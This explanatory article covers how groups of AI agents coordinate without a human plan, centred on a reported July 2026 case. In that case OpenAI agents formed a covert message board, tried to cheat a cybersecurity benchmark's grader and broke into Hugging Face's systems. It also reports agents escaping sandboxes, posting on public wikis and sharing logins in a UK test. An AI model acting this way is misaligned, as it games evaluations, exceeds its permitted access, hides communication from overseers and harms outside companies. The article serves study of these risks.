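# How groups of AI agents organise themselves: teams, delegation and recruitment without a human plan

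## What counts as spontaneous coordination among AI agents?

Coordination among AI agents means that several AI programs running at the same time divide a piece of work, pass parts of it to one another and use one another's results. Usually an engineer decides which program does what and which channel the programs use to exchange messages. Coordination is spontaneous to the extent that the programs decide these things among themselves. Computer scientists have studied for more than forty years how machines can share out tasks, but spontaneous coordination became a practical concern in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a common channel and used it to organise joint projects, chiefly to cheat on a test.

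### Agents, runs and transcripts

An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. At each step, the software around the model gives it the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with an action, such as opening a file or running a program. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Many models also write out some reasoning before they act, called the chain of thought. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents, which read files, write and execute code and call other programs, to around 2023, and their spread into wide use to early 2025.

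A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. Its budget is the amount of computation or time it may still use. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, for example, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 steps, told it at every step how many remained, and stopped it at the limit even if it had not submitted an answer. Budgets matter for teamwork because an agent that reads or writes messages for others has less left for its own task.

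A transcript records an agent's actions in one run, their results and, where available, the agent's reasoning. *Transect* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, describes evaluations in which transcripts fill hundreds of pages with the output of complex networks of agents. Since each transcript covers a single run, a researcher has to piece together a team's history from many of them.

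### Tool calls and peers

One agent can call another much as it would call a search engine. It writes a prompt, and the other agent does the job and returns a text or a file. The caller decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer, so there is little doubt about who is in charge. This is less clear when agents that are already running, each with its own task, history and budget, come across one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly distinguishes hierarchical delegation, where an orchestrating agent hands a task to a sub-agent, from delegation between peers of equal standing.

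Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that the company's agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) relays a warning from veterans of the field that many systems called multi-agent may lack real autonomy and social interaction.

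Part of the difficulty with peers comes from distributed work in general rather than from language models. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare teams of agents with networks of computers that work on one job. In both, each member has only a local view, members act at the same time and learn about one another through messages, and any member may fail. An agent can therefore act on outdated information, or overwrite a file that another agent has just finished, with nothing in its own view to warn it.

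### Three degrees of spontaneity

How spontaneous a team is depends on what people arranged beforehand, and three degrees are worth keeping apart.

In a designed team, people set the communication channels and either the roles or the rules for assigning them. Several software frameworks work this way, letting a developer give agents roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer.

In a self-organised team, people tell the agents to work together and let them decide how. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the research question then changes from how well agents perform within a given structure to what structure emerges from their local interactions. The border between self-organised and designed teams is not sharp. Anthropic gave groups of agents twelve hours, a forum and a code repository in which to build a fantasy game. The basic prompt told them to form teams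 and work with each other. Another version listed the kinds of team to form, such as core programming and play testing, and a third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. A few sentences in the prompt were therefore enough to turn a self-organised group into a designed one, though the games were poor in every version. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a study with groups of 4 to 256 agents, includes an intermediate arrangement in which people fixed the order in which the agents worked and each agent chose its own role.

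In the remaining kind, unprompted coordination, agents cooperate although nobody told them to, or even though people meant to keep them apart. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 are an example, but a small laboratory case is easier to follow. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store for notes, which the instructions presented as the agent's own, although all four shared it. Two of the agents held halves of one problem. One had to add up the digits of 861298 and the other those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, although neither had the other's number.

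The agents ran on OpenAI's model gpt-6-astra. Each agent listed the store, found it empty, and wrote its own half there, 34 for one and 39 for the other. Each then listed the store again, found the missing half under the name the task had specified, and submitted their product, 1326. In a follow-up of 50 such trials, both agents reached the right answer in 49. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and identical instructions, both reached the right answer in 0 of 50 trials.

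The instructions still played a part. Without the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of trials in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1. The task text also supplied the names under which the two halves could appear. Calling the coordination "unprompted" therefore means that people did not ask for it, though their wording may have influenced what the agents did.

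### The elements of an organisation

The vocabulary for describing these teams comes from human organisations. Division of labour means that different agents do different parts of a joint task. An assignment is a message in which one agent gives another a piece of work. Sub-delegation occurs when the recipient passes part of that work to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent's whole assignment may be to find and instruct others. Reporting means telling the agent that gave the assignment, or the group, about progress, results and failures. Recruitment means finding more agents and getting them to take part.

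Tomašev and colleagues hold that delegation involves both dividing up a task and handing over authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome. In a designed team, people can give an agent authority by instructing the others to obey it. When nobody has organised the agents, an agent has authority only to the extent that the others do what it asks.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that a current model complies with any instruction that does not plainly violate its safety training or system instructions. If agent A instructs agent B and B instructs agent C, a misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain before any agent questions it.

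### The contract net, and what happens without one

Engineers had worked out a full procedure for sharing out tasks long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out rules by which computers in a network, or nodes, distribute work through something like competitive tendering. A node with a task to give away acts as its manager and broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and states the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include, and a deadline. Idle nodes that qualify rank the announcements they have received and bid on the most attractive one. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. The winner does the work and sends back a final report, with interim reports if the manager requests them. The manager can also terminate the contract, which ends any subcontracts as well.

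Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 announces that it needs signal data from a certain area. Node 42 bids, giving its position and listing its three sensors. Node 25 awards it the contract and names the two sensors it must use.

In a contract net, no node is assigned the role of manager in advance. A contractor may split its task, invite bids for the parts and manage those smaller contracts, so a hierarchy forms as nodes divide the work. A node that receives a contract it didn't bid for can refuse and give a reason, and an idle node can advertise that it is free. Still, a contract net is a designed team, because people wrote the message types, the common language and the procedures for ranking tasks and bids, and no node ever has to persuade another.

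Suppose five agents, A to E, have to check the references in a book of four chapters and merge them into one bibliography. Under the contract net, A announces the chapters and asks bidders which library catalogues they can access. B, C, D and E each win a chapter. If D sends no report, A notices and announces D's chapter again. Finally, A merges the four lists.

Without the protocol, the five agents have only the same instruction and a shared folder. If they are copies of one model, they may well all open chapter 1, since copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In an early version of its game experiment, Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents that had started together gave their branch of the code the same name. Eventually B finds C's half-finished file and leaves a note in the folder proposing a split. The agents now have to work out for themselves everything that Smith's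 rules set in advance. B cannot know whether the others look in the folder, or when. D and E may both read that chapter 3 is free, and both begin it. C may ignore the note, since nothing obliges it to accept, and if C's budget runs out halfway, no manager is waiting for its report. Some agent also has to merge the lists, which it can do only if the others hand theirs over.

Mieczkowski and colleagues saw this sort of trouble when they let teams of up to five agents choose among twenty programming subtasks. The agents came into conflict over shared work, spent effort on communication, and were delayed by slow members. But unlike Smith's nodes, the agents in the folder write ordinary language, so they can use a note to explain a half-finished job, give a reason, or propose a rule that no engineer foresaw. Bădică and colleagues call this flexibility unprecedented, and point out that natural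 language brings back the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to avoid.

### Functional coordination and claimed teams

The same fluency makes these groups hard to study, because agents can write messages that sound like teamwork without coordinating their work. Suppose B leaves the note "Chapter 2 is done, list in folder." C had planned to do chapter 2 next, but after reading the note it answers "Taking 3 instead" and moves on to chapter 3. Now suppose B writes "Great team! I lead, you handle quality control", and C replies "Understood, quality control is mine." C then works through chapter 3, as it had planned before the note arrived, and never opens B's file.

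The note about chapter 2 led to functional coordination, in which agents change what they do because of one another's messages or work, in a way that serves a joint task. The exchange about quality control shows only a claimed team, one that agents describe in their messages or reasoning, whether or not the description affects what they do. A claimed team may also coordinate functionally. Whether this one did depends on what C would have done if B had written nothing. A transcript does not record that, so researchers need comparisons and experiments to find out.

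The distinction has precedents. An engineering article from Anthropic on testing agents distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end its run by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Abrahamsson and colleagues use a closer pair of terms, taken from earlier work by Lowe and colleagues on communication between learning agents. A message counts as positive signalling if it carries information about its sender, and as positive listening if it changes what its receiver does. Positive signalling can occur without positive listening.

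Agents can also coordinate when none of them claims to be on a team. In the main round of the shared-store experiment, 381 agents that held half of a problem read an entry written by another agent. Only 21 of them mentioned any other party in their recorded reasoning, and none of the 100 that ran on gpt-6-astra did. In the follow-up, gpt-6-astra agents wrote down their halves in all 50 trials, whether or not another agent could see them, so there is no sign that the agents wrote for a reader. This still counts as functional coordination if we accept that a task can be joint without the agents knowing it is.

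Other behaviour only resembles coordination. The 18 agents that came up with the same branch name showed correlated behaviour, which means that copies of one model act alike because they are similar, not because they communicate. Agents can also influence one another without coordinating. In another of its experiments, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Each soon reacted to what the others did, mostly by sabotaging it, but they had no joint task, at least until some of the groups negotiated a truce.

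Coordination can be functional without being efficient or successful. METR judged that some of what the July agents achieved was probably beyond any single agent, but found it difficult to determine how much of their coordination helped them towards their goals and how much distracted them.

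## How did about 1,200 isolated agents begin to work together in July 2026?

The July case began with a test of what a new model can do. On July 7, 2026, OpenAI started launching runs of a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. According to METR, there were at least tens of thousands of runs. Each agent had one task and worked in its own sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the others.

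### The test and the models

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from flaws that had affected real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in a browser component and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. An agent receives a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn the flaw into a working attack and prove it has done so by retrieving a flag, a piece of secret data that legitimate users cannot reach. The agent passes only if a second agent also reads the record of the run and judges that the first agent used the assigned flaw.

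The test is hard. When Wang and colleagues gave agents two hours per task, the best agent solved 157 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's agents' budgets varied, and some could run for days.

Some of the tasks have no solution, because a real flaw can be too weak to support an attack. According to METR, the benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unsolvable. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI instead counts the tasks that none of its models had ever solved, which came to 198, or 22%. One reason for the gap may be that OpenAI's version of the test left out the judge, so it could count a task as solved when a model had used a different flaw. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

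METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the later attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Sol's share was somewhat larger among all the agents that came across the message board. A search of transcripts for the board's location found 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol.

OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol and says it was trained partly to persist at tasks and to collaborate with other agents. Persistence kept agents working on tasks that had no solution. The company also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when they could reason more. Long effort could have made them search more widely, or agents that ran for days could have had more time to come across a message.

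### How the agents noticed one another

The agents were isolated in sandboxes, but they all installed software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted for them. It kept copies of what its users fetched in a cache, and it did not hide one user's activity from another. Agents that were stuck on their tasks searched the repository for anything helpful and found entries they had not made. METR paraphrases one agent's chain of thought as noting that the cache contained paths fetched by other users and that this was important. The entries were a by-product of ordinary installations, but an agent could infer from them that others were running at the same time.

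To converse, the agents also needed somewhere to write. An agent could create folders in the repository, and a folder's name can hold a short text. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, discovered this on the afternoon of July 8 while looking for information about that task. It made some test folders to see what else it could use this ability for.

Seven hours later it concluded that the task was impossible. The program it had to attack threw away the only output that the flaw affected, so nothing could come of it. By then the agent had noticed that many others used the same repository, and it reasoned that some of them might have the same task or a related one. At about 23:00 (all times here are UTC) it created a folder with this name:

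`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

"PHASEONE" came from the name of the target program, and "ARV010841" identified the flaw. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the output. The name began with "zz" because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put it at the top. Later messages kept the prefix.

OpenAI puts the first write to the board at 16:01, seven hours before the first message METR reports. The two accounts probably refer to different events, since PHASEONE10841 made its first test folder at about 16:01. By 17:00, well before that first message, some agents had begun to communicate in another part of the repository, which PHASEONE10841 did not know about. Agents therefore had the same idea at least twice within hours, though the later board soon became far more popular.

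### Why strangers understood the message

The folder name would mean little to a person, but other agents found it quickly and immediately worked out how to post their own messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its chain of thought. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests that they could do so because writer and reader were copies of the same or a similar model, working on the same or similar tasks. A reader that had spent hours with the same benchmark and repository would know most of what the message left out. The similarity that makes copies collide when they choose branch names may therefore also help them understand one another's notes.

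OpenAI also points to training. Its research model went through part of its training while agents there were using an earlier unintended board, and OpenAI thinks this made using the repository in this way more obvious during the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the habit further back, to authorised exercises in which agents delegate work through a tool provided for that. The company believes the models generalised from those exercises to channels nobody had provided.

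The two explanations are compatible, and neither organisation ran an experiment to separate them. METR could not have, because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident. If OpenAI is right about training, the July agents were less inventive than they look, because they had practised before the test.

The instructions might also have contributed. The experiment with the shared store showed that a single clause can determine whether agents read one another's notes. METR reports that the July instructions told each agent to use only its assigned flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot check the rest of the wording.

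When answers and new messages appeared, PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It apparently did not realise that its own request had set the example.

### From 53 agents to about 1,200

Three hours after the request for help, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, an average of 22 each. Only 23 more agents joined in the next three hours, bringing the totals to 76 agents and 1,953 messages. METR's data show that many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches of runs on July 10 and 11, so the board did not reach its final size by spreading ever faster through the original group. By the time these later agents joined, the board was already full of messages.

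By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the agents running. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 runs, 1,200 would be 6% of them.

The raw record contains about 1.2 million entries with the "zz" prefix, but most are fragments of files, which the agents had to cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit into folder names. METR reassembled or identified roughly 6,000 files and counted about 63,000 separate messages. It expects that a few thousand more messages escaped its sorting.

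### From questions to shared findings

On the first evening, many messages were questions or requests, like the one that had started the board. An agent with the handle 9180 asked another, LIBRAW42535, for a solution that 9180 thought would fit its own task. LIBRAW42535 replied that it was working on a different program, but offered to review what 9180 had if 9180 sent the exact software version and some further details.

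In the days that followed, agents increasingly posted what they had found or thought of. METR counted 37,386 messages sent from July 7 to 13 that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions and requests, and 6,716 results. The sorting relied largely on each message's opening word, and the first category was broad enough to include answers, thanks and urgent alerts. Part of the shift is therefore to be expected once questions begin to receive replies.

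The subject of the messages also changed. In the early hours, most of the agents' joint work aimed at valid solutions to particular tasks. This suited agents that had the same task, and many did. If OpenAI spread 20,000 runs evenly over 898 tasks, each task would have had more than 20 agents. Some formed what they called "exact task teams" with their "exact duplicates".

Agents with the same task could find each other easily because they often put the task's number in their handles. For example, 23619B, 23619E and 23619F exchanged messages and probably all had task 23619. Agents with the same task can use each other's notes without adapting them and avoid repeating approaches that have already failed. One can also continue after the other has stopped. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for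 PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 sent them, and the other agent later became a leading coordinator.

### Projects that spanned tasks

Agents with different tasks could also share problems. Early on July 9, an agent called 10147 reported that its container, the software environment in which it worked, had crashed and restarted, and asked whether anyone else had seen this. Others questioned it, and it described the event in a series of messages. More agents were then reset, and the first theory was that this happened when memory ran out. That theory lost support when agents that had been using little memory reported resets too. Another agent declared that resets came at regular intervals and predicted the next one, but others soon pointed out that the prediction was wrong.

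Large waves of resets around midnight on July 10 still surprised the agents. Some then wrote programs to record resets automatically. One agent's program posted to the board at regular intervals, so that a gap in the posts would show when its container had gone down.

No single agent could have compared resets in this way, because each saw only its own. The agents also changed their views in response to one another's reports, so this was functional coordination, not just a claimed team. However, METR's impression is that the recording program eventually revealed one rather minor detail of how the resets worked.

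The largest projects arose from a shared mistake. Within hours of the first message, agents had found a shortcut that produced the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper by Wang and colleagues, and concluded from it that a judge would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the assigned flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

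Because the agents believed they had to get past a judge, those with hundreds of different tasks now faced the same obstacle, and a way around it that worked for one would work for all. Nearly all the large projects that followed were attempts to cheat the test, and one grew into an intrusion into other companies' systems. METR believes that efforts to get past the imagined judge made up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until that intrusion began.

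The board had helped spread the mistake along with the findings. It was hard for the agents to correct, because they were scored only after submitting their answers, when their runs were normally over. OpenAI notes that all this work did not improve the agents' scores.

### The turn to Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Some agents hoped to find information there about how the test was scored. On the morning of July 10, an agent called 38148c found login credentials for the platform that people had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. METR reports two working credentials and OpenAI reports 14, but both place the event at about 09:40. The Hugging Face effort remained one of several projects for the rest of that day.

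At about 04:40 on July 11, the same agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent repeated the result and posted it for the others. Only about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part until then, but the share began to climb steeply at around 06:00. By midday, hundreds of agents had left other projects. At 16:00, when one agent gained much deeper access, most of the messages on the board were about Hugging Face.

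About 700 agents took part in the attack, under 60% of the 1,200 that used the board at some point. Many of the 1,200 were not there on July 11, so the participation rate among agents already on the board better shows how readily they joined. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The other roughly 200 participants must have arrived more recently, and METR found that agents that discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly.

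These figures include every agent that participated, however slightly, and METR cautions that some may have contributed only briefly before moving on. A few agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes some that saw what was going on and called it unethical.

The agents moved quickly partly because they had already found one another and agreed on a channel, a message format and a way to send files. An agent that read the board for one project would also see news about another, and could switch to it without leaving the group.

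### The sudden end of many runs

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. They came from two batches that had started at different times. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had ended by early that morning.

METR does not know why the runs stopped. It thinks an outside process probably killed them, because so many ended together and it saw no agents discussing a moment when their budgets would all run out. But it did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI's list of key events does not include the stop.

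Activity on the board then fell sharply. Many ordinary members disappeared along with the coordinators, so the effect of losing the coordinators cannot be separated from the effect of losing the others. The agents may also have become less interested because they had found nothing useful about the scoring.

The remaining agents kept making progress even as the number of messages fell. METR describes the attack as winding down on July 12 and 13, but OpenAI lists 13 further events for those two days, several of which seriously extended the agents' access. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI did not stop the test until July 19, after a security alert, and linked its agents to the intrusion a day later.

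### Who investigated, and what they could see

Most of this chronology comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI invited them to examine the agents' behaviour, and they worked on its premises for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and the 1.2 million entries from the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

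For their first two visits, the three investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The third visit added a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR believes this gave it a little over 90% of what agents did on the main board between July 7 and 13. A small part of the agents' communication took place elsewhere. The investigators could read only a fraction of this material themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the participation figures are estimates.

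METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

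The two organisations published on the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims, but OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own account, so their agreement on a point is not fully independent evidence for it.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It covered June 26 to July 13 and seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and how they collaborated. The limits excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, the agents' later break-in to the company's own infrastructure, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's explanation of the training's role therefore rests on its own evidence. The investigators also did not examine whether the July case was part of a wider pattern.

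## Has it happened outside that one case?

Agents had organised themselves before July 2026, and some did so again afterwards. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI's models, and none is as well documented as the July board. As in July, the agents cooperated mostly to get around the limits of a test or a training task. The cases can be compared by whether anyone told the agents to cooperate, what channel they used, what they exchanged, whether roles appeared, and what evidence survives.

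### The boards of May and June

OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages in the company's package repository for almost two months before PHASEONE10841 asked for help there. OpenAI dates the first message to May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file from a protein database and could not reach it. The agent reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and saved a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

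The next day, other agents exploring the repository began to find notes like these. They added their own requests, and over time the notes grew into a message board. Nobody had told these agents to cooperate. They could post without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing software, which also let them save files.

Agents can also start a message board without meaning to. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning of agents in training, it found that some had first written notes in a shared place as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found these notes, sometimes inferred that they were not alone, and realised that they could use the place to collaborate. The experiment with the shared store began in much the same way.

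At first the messages asked for missing files. By late June, agents were also posting commands, their output, and login details. The first two-way exchange that OpenAI has confirmed took place on June 17, but the board must have been useful before then, because agents that gained internet access on May 26 relied partly on information they had found on the board. Since agents used what they found, this was functional coordination.

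There is little evidence of roles. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the repository on July 6. In it, an agent working on June 26 noticed that other agents, with different tasks, had made a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. It also seems to have discussed instructions from another agent, which it described as coordinating. So an agent may have been handing out work almost two weeks before the July coordinators appeared, but one transcript cannot show whether the others followed its instructions.

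People at OpenAI noticed parts of this at the time. An internal team saw an agent use the board around May 26. On June 27, security staff traced unusual network activity to a test and its improvised board, and advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy use brought the repository down late on July 4. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, kept its storage, and had a new server running on July 6 without the old messages.

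The July board was set up by new agents. They started after the replacement, with none of the old messages to read, and PHASEONE10841 needed hours to come up with messaging. The research model connected the two boards, because its training had overlapped with the earlier board. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) relays an account by OpenAI staff at a security conference, according to which the agents were persistent and set up a new version of their board that used folder names instead of files. This account makes it sound as if one group had carried on.

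### Agents that found the July board later

METR's copy of the July board runs to July 19, six days past the end of its inquiry. In those last six days, METR found many signed messages from a new set of agents that had rediscovered the board. To sign a message, an agent attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so that readers can check who wrote it. The first group had started signing messages only on July 13, and METR concludes that the later agents picked up the practice from them. METR did not investigate the later agents further.

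If METR is right, a convention stayed in use after most of the agents that had introduced it were gone. Their messages remained on the board and served as examples, so they did not need to train successors.

The size of this later wave is uncertain. METR gives counts for the whole copy and for July 7 to 13, which differ by 389 messages that METR could sort by type, 694 files and about 6,600 entries that it could not sort. Yet METR writes of "many more" signed messages than the 429 it had counted up to July 13, so the sorting rules may have missed much of what the later agents wrote. Files make up a larger share of the later traffic, since 12% of all files date from after July 13, compared with less than 1% of the sorted messages.

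OpenAI describes an event on July 19 that may belong to the same wave. Agents running on a different unreleased model found code and keys that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. This model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but had different late-stage training. Agents can evidently build on a group's work without running on the model that produced it. OpenAI does not report whether the July 19 agents also read or wrote messages on the board.

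### A German wiki with 18,000 posts

The largest other case came to light on September 4, 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by agents on public websites, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language site that had received 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI has acknowledged the case, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

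The agents had to look up facts on the web, usually in a series of five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds to answer a follow-up question it had not seen before. Under these time limits, an answer another agent had already found was very valuable. The agents were supposed to only read the web, but they found a way to write on the wiki.

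Cooperation developed in stages. On May 11, an agent tried to edit a public wiki other than DSE wiki. The first successful post on DSE wiki followed on May 24, and for the next three weeks agents mainly posted lists of links useful for their tasks. Activity jumped on June 16, when agents began addressing messages to one another, asking for answers and pooling their results. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, counts about 13,000 edits in the following week, most of the total.

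The posts stopped abruptly on June 22, a day after computers linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues think the company probably intervened. A last burst of edits, on a different topic, came on July 1 and 2.

Some of the agents' writing clearly responded to events. On June 19, an agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, and a notice on the wiki gave the location of such a copy. The "zz" prefix on the July board served a different purpose, and METR suspects that PHASEONE10841 got the idea from a repository whose name happened to start that way. The similar prefixes are therefore poor evidence that one group copied the other.

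On June 20, an agent posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. This looks like functional coordination, though the only evidence of the second agent's success is its own report. Von Arx and colleagues could read what agents wrote on the wiki, but not their reasoning or what they did elsewhere. The backup page certainly existed, but it is harder to establish whether an agent submitted an answer because it had read it on the wiki, since the submission went to OpenAI.

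The lack of transcripts also makes it hard to tell how many agents took part. According to the news report *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the posts appeared under 3,700 different names over six weeks. Each name averaged about five posts, compared with more than 50 messages per agent on the July board. But one agent may have used several names, and nobody outside OpenAI can trace the wiki names to individual runs, as METR could with the July handles.

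Von Arx and colleagues mainly report pooled answers and shared techniques, not coordinators or assignments. The task may explain the difference. An agent can use a posted answer without anyone telling it to, whereas the July projects had many parts that somebody had to do.

### Was the wiki group separate?

Von Arx and colleagues believe the wiki agents were probably a different group from the July agents. Their reason, reported by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, is that the agents on the wiki and related sites had permission to read the web, while the July agents had to escape from a closed environment to reach it. The tasks and dates also suggest separate groups, since the wiki agents looked up statistics and had stopped posting on DSE wiki by July 2, before the July test runs began.

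The case for separating them from the agents on the May and June boards is weaker. Some of those agents were also allowed to use the web. OpenAI reports that on May 13 an agent in a training experiment with internet access was looking for the same protein file as the agent that had left the first note. The dates are also close. The first attempt to edit a public wiki came one day before that note. The jump in direct messages on DSE wiki began on June 16, and the first two-way exchange that OpenAI has confirmed in its repository happened less than an hour into June 17.

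Two such coincidences prove little, especially since agents in the repository had probably exchanged information earlier. But they would make sense if the same model, or models at a similar stage of training, had been running in both places. Von Arx and colleagues do not know whether the wiki tasks belonged to training or testing, so the question remains open.

Other sites turned up within days. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. Axios reports that by September 10, a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds were just a handful of posts, many had not been independently confirmed, and most had no established link to any company.

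Two of the finds involved cooperation on a smaller scale. Nolan reports that agents on simple text-sharing sites exchanged more than 100 messages, some of them to solve a single task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and left links there to help one another. Both cases resemble the "exact task teams" on the July board more than its large projects.

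This way of searching can only find agents that write like the ones already known. It would probably miss another developer's agents, which would have different habits. A long list of sites therefore shows that one group, or several closely related ones, used many channels, not that many unrelated groups formed.

### Offers of help in a British test

METR writes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, citing the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's 2026 *Incident Report* supports a narrower claim. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, which took place between July 25 and 28, it found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

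Only one of the four main behaviours AISI describes involves cooperation. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent had deliberately published the login to its own account so that others in the same test could find it, and wrote the instructions afterwards. The offer was thus more than a side effect of careless work. And because later agents acted on it, there was functional coordination, even if the help went mainly from earlier agents to later ones.

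This was a message board in the broad sense of a shared place where agents leave text for one another. But AISI's summary mentions no conversation between the agents, no pooling of results and no division of labour. It also doesn't give the number of agents that took up the offer. According to TechSpot, an agent in the same test, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into an account that another agent had created, so it too used another agent's work, but without being offered it.

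AISI has better evidence than the researchers who studied the wiki, because it holds the transcripts of all 122 runs and searched them automatically and by hand. It also knows how many agents did not behave this way. Of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, its summary describes only one in which an agent offered to collaborate.

### Moltbook, a forum made for agents

Moltbook differs from all these cases because people built it for agents to talk to one another. The site, a discussion forum modeled on Reddit, opened on January 28, 2026. By January 31, more than 150,000 agents had registered. They had set up over 2,200 communities on particular topics and were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day, more than twice what the wiki agents wrote in six weeks.

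The number of communities is weak evidence of joint work, however, because a single agent can found a community and others can post in it without helping each other. The German wiki was a much smaller exchange, but it could have had a larger effect on what agents did, because a post there might contain an answer that another agent needed within 65 seconds.

It is also hard to know how much of Moltbook came from the agents. People connected their agents to the site and could tell them what to write. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments, about 12 seconds apart. This is a sign of bot farming, in which someone runs accounts in bulk. But human influence faded quickly as agents replied to one another, so people may have started many conversations without controlling where they went.

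### How independent are these cases?

The groups differ most in the evidence they left and in whether roles appeared:

| Group | Told to cooperate? | Channel | What agents exchanged | Roles | Surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, May 12 to early July | No | Files and notes in a package repository | Requests, commands, results, logins | One mention of a coordinator | OpenAI's account; one transcript seen by METR |
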